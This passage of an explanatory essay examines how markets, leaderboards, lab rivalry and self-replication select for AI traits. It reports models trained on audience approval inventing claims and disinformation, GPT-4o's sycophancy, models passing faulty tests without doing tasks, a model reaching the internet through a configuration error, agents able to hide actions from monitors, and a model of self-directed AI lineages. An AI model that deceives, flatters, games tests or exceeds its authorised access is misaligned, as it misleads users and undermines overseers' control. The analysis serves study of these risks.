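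The condition without payments was a neutral control, with at least as much turnover as either market had on average. Accuracy drifted upwards there, so a bias in how the model rewrote the prompts cannot explain the fall to 10%. Such a bias may explain part of the rise to 94% in the market with fines, although final accuracy there was significantly higher than in the control. Agents in the market with fines also wrote more by the end, but not significantly more than agents in the control, so that change may not be due to selection.

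Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real AI systems charge for tokens or limit them. A buyer who compares prices and never checks the answers therefore creates conditions similar to the study's market with token charges. Most real buyers care about both cost and accuracy, a combination the researchers did not test.

### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies selection by a simulated audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on the messages and picked one.

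El and Zou trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful, and afterwards used GPT-4o to check messages about new products, candidates and articles for false or harmful content.

With text feedback, the results were as follows.

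| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which sound more dramatic than absolute ones. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, means that Qwen went from about one false post in 60 to one in 21. Llama's posts became more truthful. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

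Deception also explains little of the success. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every extra misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. The rest must have come from other changes, which may include exaggerations that GPT-4o did not count as false. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material, while the pitch after text feedback praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentioned silicone. Specific details may make a pitch more persuasive, and a model that learns to supply them may start inventing some. False claims would then be a correlated trait, like the wrong answers in the market with token charges.

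#### What a simulated audience leaves out

The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not compare them with the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might penalise fabrication. They also tested Llama's product descriptions on people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But these people never received the products either, so they could not check claims such as what a watch case was made of.

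The audience also affected which vices training selected for. El and Zou repeated the experiment with the same model simulating people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by biographies. Training again helped the models win. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average and populist language by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%.

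Simulated customers may become more realistic as people let AI agents shop for them. El and Zou note that a seller would then be trying to persuade a language model, which their training setup already rewards.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

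According to one user's comparison of the system prompts, reported in Fortune (2025), the earlier prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the revised one told it to be warm but honest and to avoid flattery. The article also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought the problem came from how companies train these models and not only from a few words in the prompt.

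OpenAI's own explanations support him. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

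OpenAI's process for choosing which version to release also failed. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that a version known internally as "HH" won because users came back more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

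OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, so the version with the highest fitness was the worse one by the company's own standard. OpenAI corrected the mistake within days because it still controlled which version ran. Users had helped select the flattering version in a small test, and their feedback helped prompt its removal once far more people had tried it. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

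#### Whether people generally prefer flattery

The evidence on whether people reward flattery is more mixed than the episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between AI answers. It calculated the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

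| Source of the choices | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers picking the more helpful answer | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement concerned true claims, where agreeing is right. But when someone made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured answers that went along with it, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured answers that did not. A developer can therefore get different behaviour by asking different people or by asking them a different question. A language model did the grading in this study and matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

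A mild preference can have a large effect if selection repeats. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. If each round of selection multiplied the ratio of agreeable to less agreeable variants by 28.4/19.8, or about 1.43, agreeable variants that started at 10% of the population would reach 80% after ten rounds.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis of training on human preferences. More optimisation can amplify a bias towards flattery, but the bias has to come from the reward learned from people's choices. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, the direction of drift depends on a covariance between endorsing the user and the learned reward, much like the selection term in the Price equation. It adds that raters who work under the same conditions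 may share the same bias. A company will not detect a shared bias by checking whether its raters agree with each other.

### A model that some users would not give up

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After users protested, it restored the model for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update by then, so these users were not asking for that version back. OpenAI (2026) says some of them needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

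OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to software developers. The #keep4o movement opposed the decision, and its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called it the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to recreate the model for themselves.

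According to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Even 0.1% of 500 million users would be half a million people. The episode shows that a small share of users can keep a model available for months after its developer wanted to retire it.

OpenAI says the group's feedback also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got more personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT but deliberately gave its successors some of the traits that users had valued in it.

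An assistant can be kind while telling someone they are wrong, but warmth and flattery may still be correlated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who responds to demand for a warmer assistant therefore needs to test separately whether it is still honest.

### Leaderboards as a selection criterion

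Buyers who cannot test dozens of models often look at public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that such rankings affect which models people use and how much publicity, funding and revenue companies get. It also shows that people can manipulate the rankings, for example by voting strategically or by choosing questions that suit one model.

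Companies can gain an advantage on a leaderboard without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers have a conflict of interest because they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

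Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to find out how much luck contributes to a score. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average. Two different versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

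Publishing a lucky score misleads buyers but doesn't make the model worse. If the company also builds on the winning model, voters' tastes, including a liking for long answers, start to shape later models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a language model told to prefer longer answers could reproduce 57.1% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena. It also warns that correcting for one such bias can shift the pressure to another, so a developer who removes the advantage of long answers may select more strongly for flattery.

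Developers can also train their next model on data from the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. Companies whose models appear most often can therefore learn most about what voters like, which helps them stay at the top.

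### Buyers who check the results

Some buyers can tell whether a system has done its job. A company that uses an AI agent to write software can run the code, and an accountant can compare an agent's totals with the bank's. The market with fines provides the clearest experimental evidence that such buyers select for reliability. Pilgrim and colleagues also expect poor agents to do worse in fields where people verify the work.

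But the researchers caught every wrong answer. Suppose buyers catch only a fraction *d* of them and impose the same fine of 500 units. An agent then earns on average

100 − 500*d*(1 − *a*)

per round. If buyers catch half of the errors, an agent needs an accuracy of 60% to break even. If they catch a third, it needs 40%. If they catch only one in five, an agent that is always wrong breaks even. Buyers could make up for this with larger fines, but a customer who simply stops paying cannot impose a penalty five times the price of an answer.

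Competition pushes companies to work on reliability. In December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. He asked in a memo for better speed, reliability and personalization, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Newsday. Personalization can conflict with reliability, because an assistant that knows its users may correct them less often. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models.

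Business buyers also check only part of what they pay for. Tests can show that a program gives the right output, but they may miss a security flaw or code that nobody will be able to maintain later. Since models can learn to pass faulty tests without doing the task, a buyer who relies on tests alone may select for the same cheating that developers see in training. Selection is probably better in coding than in companionship or political advice, but how much better depends on how thoroughly buyers check.

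### What buyers can observe

Whether buyers select for a quality depends on when they find out about it and whether it affects them.

| Quality | When the buyer finds out |
|---|---|
| Price, speed, friendliness | During the first conversation |
| Whether code runs or a total is right | After a check |
| Whether a confident answer on an unfamiliar subject is true | Perhaps never |
| Dependence on the assistant, or the results of its advice | After weeks or months |
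| Harm to people who did not choose the system | Perhaps never, and the buyer may even gain from it |

Selection is strongest for the qualities in the first row, because every user notices them and can act on them immediately. A friendly assistant that is wrong about medicine can do well among people who don't know enough medicine to notice the errors.

#### Effects that appear late

Some effects appear only after a typical product test has ended. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied ChatGPT's effect on emotional well-being by surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month, according to the New York Times. Even a month is too short to tell whether someone has lost friends or stayed in a bad job because of an assistant's advice.

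By the time users notice that an assistant is harming them, the developer may have passed the cause on to later versions. Suppose a habit of the assistant harms people after six months, and the developer builds a new version from the current favourite every three months. Two later versions will have inherited the habit before the first user leaves because of it. If the developer measures success by how often people return, a habit that makes them dependent on the assistant will even count as an improvement until they leave.

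#### Harm to third parties

Buyers of AI systems have little reason to avoid harm that falls on someone else. In El and Zou's sales task, the shop buys the system, but the shop's customer is the one it misleads. In the election task, the candidate wins votes while the public gets the disinformation. El and Zou point out that the organisation using the system usually bears the costs of such harm only if a court finds it liable.

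Liability can change what buyers select for, but only if enforcement is frequent enough. Suppose the shop earns an extra $2 from each misleading pitch and pays a $1,000 penalty each time a regulator proves deception. The more deceptive model remains more profitable unless the regulator proves deception in more than one of every 500 misleading pitches. United States law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, so the effect of liability depends more on how often anyone detects violations than on new rules.

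A developer can also refuse to supply what a buyer would pay for. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, although they found no comparable restrictions for sales or social media. A campaign that was also refused could train an open model instead, as El and Zou did in their main experiment.

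## Rivalry between AI laboratories

A developer that turns customers away, or holds a model back for more testing, gives its rivals a chance to take its business. Suppose one laboratory tests each model for three months before release and a rival tests for three weeks. If customers want the newest model, the careful laboratory may lose so many of them that it has to close, or it may survive by cutting its own tests to three weeks. Three-month testing disappears either way, through selection if the laboratory closes and through adaptation if it changes its policy.

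It is harder to notice when a laboratory's values adapt to competition, because the laboratory still has a testing policy and its models still pass. If its staff have come to believe that three weeks of testing is enough, its systems still match its values, but only because those values have changed.

A laboratory may cut its tests while wishing it could keep them, so a lower standard doesn't always mean that its values have changed. One sign that it still values long tests is support for a rule that would make every laboratory, including itself, test for three months. A laboratory that had stopped valuing them would want such a rule only if it expected the rule to hurt its rivals more.

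A company's values can also change when people leave. If 60 of a laboratory's 100 staff favour long tests and 30 of them resign in protest, support falls from 60% to 43%, although nobody has changed their mind. In 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A resignation like his may put pressure on a company, but it also removes a critic from its staff.

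### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

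A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* measures enmity, so when *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The weight of skill is measured by *µ*. When *µ* is large, the teams differ so much in capability that cutting back on safety rarely changes who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

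*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

and teams choose full safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of ½.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is Δ/*e* or less, the runner-up would rather lose than take that risk, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is large enough. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI causes a disaster 70% of the time.

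Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Weight of skill (*µ*) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
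| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

The risk falls as skill matters more, and it usually rises with the number of teams. This complicates the first condition, because a larger field offers more variety but also puts more pressure on every team. But the risk can fall with more teams when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = ½ and *µ* = 5, it is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams cut safety in that case and the best of five is rarely weak.

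The race is more dangerous when teams know about their rivals, because a team that knows a competitor is close also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the outcome. Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and full knowledge, halving the enmity *e* reduces it from 67% to 42%.

This race makes every team less careful. It doesn't favour reckless teams over careful ones, because the most capable team wins in all three cases. Safety can therefore decline even if no company fails.

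The model describes a single race with a single winner. It also gives every team nothing after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes a disaster harms all teams equally. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors deploy early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. A company that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway may see little point in waiting, since it would lose the prize and still suffer the disaster.

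### When regulation helps and when it does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model in which developers copy whoever earns more. Safe developers take precautions in every round, which reduces their earnings. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and work *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out everything they have earned.

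In a short race, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and two safe developers racing each other can each expect winnings of 1 per unit of time. A safe developer who races an unsafe one wins nothing.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
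| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Harmful |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Useful |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | None |

At 60%, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones. But if half of all developers are safe, the safe ones average 0.5 and the unsafe ones 0.9, so others copy the unsafe ones. In general, developers are better off if all of them are safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*,

but copying favours safety only when

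*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%, and regulation helps between them. Above 78%, developers come to act safely without regulation. Below 33%, regulation delays a prize that would have been worth the risk to developers.

In a long race, earnings in each round matter more than the final prize, and safe developers outcompete unsafe ones when the chance of disaster is 60%. Han and colleagues also find that in some long races, encouraging developers to take risks would increase their average winnings. They include a third type of developer, who starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. If inspectors rarely catch violations, this type resists unsafe developers better than one who is always safe, but it does worse if inspectors catch them often.

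The claim that regulation can be harmful needs a qualification, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average winnings and leave out losses to people outside the race. Their results also hold when a disaster harms the other developers in the race. A regulator who included the public's losses could reasonably intervene at a risk far below 33%.

### What the laboratories did in 2026

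In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires of itself as its models become more capable. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, it would do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor and Transformer. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result for teams that know each other's capabilities, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

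In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They disagreed about what should follow, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The statement shows that many insiders feel the pressure the race models describe, but it doesn't show how strongly that pressure affects company decisions.

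Some companies did slow down. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

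OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own systems. The pauses fit Han and colleagues' assumption that an unsafe developer suffers some of the damage itself, but they are weak evidence that a company will slow down mainly to protect others.

Anthropic provided stronger evidence on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it.

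The delay also sets Anthropic back more than it would have a year earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve a year earlier. However, UA.News reports that Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost progress. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

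Anthropic weakened its written promise in February but made a costly choice for safety in November. A company's published policy is therefore an imperfect guide to how it will behave, and a change in policy doesn't prove that its values have changed.

On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Amodei likewise called for legislation that would bind his own company. Their support for industry-wide rules suggests that both companies want more safety than they think they can pursue alone without falling behind. But both are market leaders, so they might also gain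 from rules that burden smaller rivals.

### Whether competition rewards safety

In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, responds to calls for a slowdown by arguing that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. But the harm to Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was testing, so it did not depend on anyone buying an unsafe product.

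Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect among customers in some cases, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

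This testimony comes from someone whose company benefits if people believe it, and he gives no figures for how much rivals changed. The mechanism is still plausible, since laboratories compete hard for a small number of skilled researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, which encourages them to build powerful systems faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension and calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

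Investors' preferences are harder to infer. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so the delay at least did not cause a collapse. But a broker recommended the shares for the first time that day, and they also joined an MSCI stock index, according to the Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. It also reports Semafor editor Reed Albergotti's argument that slowing down benefits the laboratories financially because each more capable model costs more to build. If he is right, investors may have been rewarding lower spending rather than greater safety.

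Insurers could reward safety by charging careful companies less, but premiums would reflect only the losses a company might have to pay. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. If a catastrophe caused $10 trillion of damage, a company of that value could cover only 15% of it, even if it lost everything. Neither the company nor its insurer would have a financial reason to prevent the rest. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm but argues that liability alone is not enough.

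Aviation provides evidence for both sides. Boudry and Friederich cite it as an industry in which safety improved amid hard competition. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Airlines can't reject a plane for a fault its maker has concealed. Likewise, much of a laboratory's safety work happens before release, where buyers can't see it, so a rival can cut that work without losing buyers' trust.

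### Agreements between laboratories

An agreement can change which behaviour earns more. In the short race with a 60% chance of disaster, when half of all developers are safe, unsafe developers earn an average of 0.9 and safe ones 0.5. If an agreement fined unsafe developers 45% of their winnings, their average would fall just below 0.5. Copying would then favour safety, and selection would move toward what the developers collectively prefer.

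The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains no such penalty. Its provisions on internal controls and outside auditors are voluntary and have no legal force. A company that broke its promises might lose customers or staff, but only if someone found out. UA.News notes that OpenAI's proposal for limits also specifies no consequences for a company that exceeds them.

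Outside evaluators could make violations easier to detect. In a pilot review, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators the same access as employees. According to thezvi, they have only partly kept that promise because full access is expensive and would expose trade secrets.

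Sharing information can also backfire. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in November for shared measures of AI progress and for agreement on the monitoring that companies need before crossing each threshold. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that sharing the measures without that agreement could be dangerous. With two teams and *µ* = 2, the risk rises from zero to 42% when both learn each other's capabilities. Information about safeguards is less likely to have this effect. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems* describes talks about testing models that the two companies already sell. Such tests would reveal little about how close either company is to its next model.

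#### The charge that agreements protect incumbents

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to reduce output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint slowdown could count as such an agreement. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked in September for a waiver that would let laboratories discuss joint limits. Later that month, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of illegally agreeing to slow down, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

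Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption from competition law "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption. Both objections still allow companies to share technical warnings, but they are more of an obstacle to a joint limit on the pace of development, the measure that would relieve the pressure in the race models.

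Clubic describes a European case that shows how cooperation can reduce quality. Several carmakers developed emissions technology together, then agreed not to do better than the law required, so none of them could win customers with a cleaner car. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

An agreement among AI laboratories could stop them from competing by cutting tests short while still letting them compete on safety. If every company promised to test its models for at least three months, none could gain by testing for three weeks, but a company could still attract customers by testing for six months. If they promised to test for exactly three months, that would also set a maximum, and competition could no longer select for more testing.

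A limit on the pace of development could protect incumbents even if it reduced the pressure to cut tests. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on a capability measure, a newcomer with better safeguards scores 60, and nobody may improve by more than 10% a year. If both grow at the limit, the newcomer stays 40% behind, and the second condition fails because the company with weaker safeguards keeps its lead. If the limit applies only above 100, the newcomer can catch up. Amodei wants his proposed law to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he would let a regulator set the threshold.

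Compliance costs can also take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $20 million annual audit takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% at one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but a small company with a very capable model might be as dangerous as a large one.

Companies outside an agreement also limit what it can achieve. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a complete halt by American companies would use up that lead within a year. A partial slowdown could last longer. Amodei wants to extend that time by restricting exports of advanced chips while the United States negotiates with China over AI safety.

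## Whether selection would go on favouring helpful systems as people lose control over copying

Laboratories can slow down only while people decide which AI systems run and how many copies exist. Lo and Zhao model what selection would favour once that control ends and AI systems spread through their own success. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao find that such dependence would lead selection to favour helpful systems only if people direct their help to the AI systems that benefit them.

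### How the model works

A lineage in the model consists of AI instances that share a policy, such as the copies of one family of models. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, an instance is either aligned and helps people, or self-directed and only replicates. Lineages differ in how often their instances help, and pass this aligned share, *f*, on to the next generation.

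Most generations are normal. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance earns enough to pay for *m* new instances. An aligned one can pay for only *m*(1 − *c*), because helping uses up a fraction *c* of its earnings.

With probability *p*, a shock hits something the whole lineage shares, such as its weights or power supply. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026, and a fault in the common model could stop all of them. After a shock, an instance leaves successors only if it recovers. It leaves *H* successors if people restore it and *A* if the lineage restores it without their help.

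People may also reward instances in normal generations, with data, hardware or money worth a fraction *B* of normal earnings. They support an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* is their targeting accuracy. At 0.5 they support both kinds equally, and at 1 they never make a mistake. An instance therefore leaves, on average:

| | In a shock | In a normal generation |
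|---|---|---|
| Aligned | *sH* + *A* | *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*) |
| Self-directed | (1 − *s*)*H* + *A* | *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) |

If a lineage grows by a factor of *G*₁ in a shock and *G*₂ in a normal generation, its long-run growth rate is the expected logarithm

*p* log *G*₁ + (1 − *p*) log *G*₂.

Because growth compounds, a single generation with no survivors cancels any number of good ones.

For example, suppose shocks occur in 2% of generations and helping reduces an instance's successors by 5%. People target perfectly and give no rewards, and no lineage can restore itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock, which kills it. A lineage that always helps survives, but has 5% fewer successors in every normal generation. A lineage in which 40% of instances help has only 2% fewer and still has survivors after a shock, so its overall growth rate is the highest of all.

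### Why benefits for everyone do not favour the helpful lineage

AI systems that help people might make them rich enough to build 20% more hardware for AI. If every lineage gets an equal share of that hardware, a self-directed instance leaves 1.2*m* successors in a normal generation and an aligned one leaves 1.2 × 0.95*m* = 1.14*m*. Both lineages grow faster, but an aligned instance still leaves 5% fewer successors than a self-directed one.

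The same problem arises after a shock if people restore all instances alike. The helpful lineage then spends resources on helping people, but its competitors benefit equally. So a lineage can depend completely on people and still gain no advantage over its competitors by helping them.

### The main theorem

Lo and Zhao derive the aligned share that selection favours. Let *r* = 2*s* − 1, the gap between the chance that people support an aligned instance and the chance that they support a self-directed one. If *r* is zero, selection favours no alignment. If *rB* is at least *c*, targeted rewards cover the cost of helping and selection favours full alignment. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with *r* in place of relatedness. Otherwise the favoured share is

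*p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*)/(*c* − *rB*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/*r*,

or 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. The three terms have names:

- Hedge: the value of alignment as insurance. It rises when shocks are more frequent and when helping costs less.
- Leakage: the loss of that value because people mistakenly support self-directed instances, which get the protection without paying for it.
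- Substitution: the loss because the lineage can restore itself and needs less protection from people.

With no rewards, the hedge is simply *p*/*c*. If shocks have a probability of 0.02 and helping costs 0.05, the formula gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy | Self-restoration as a share of human capacity | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
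| 0.775 or lower | 0 | 0 |

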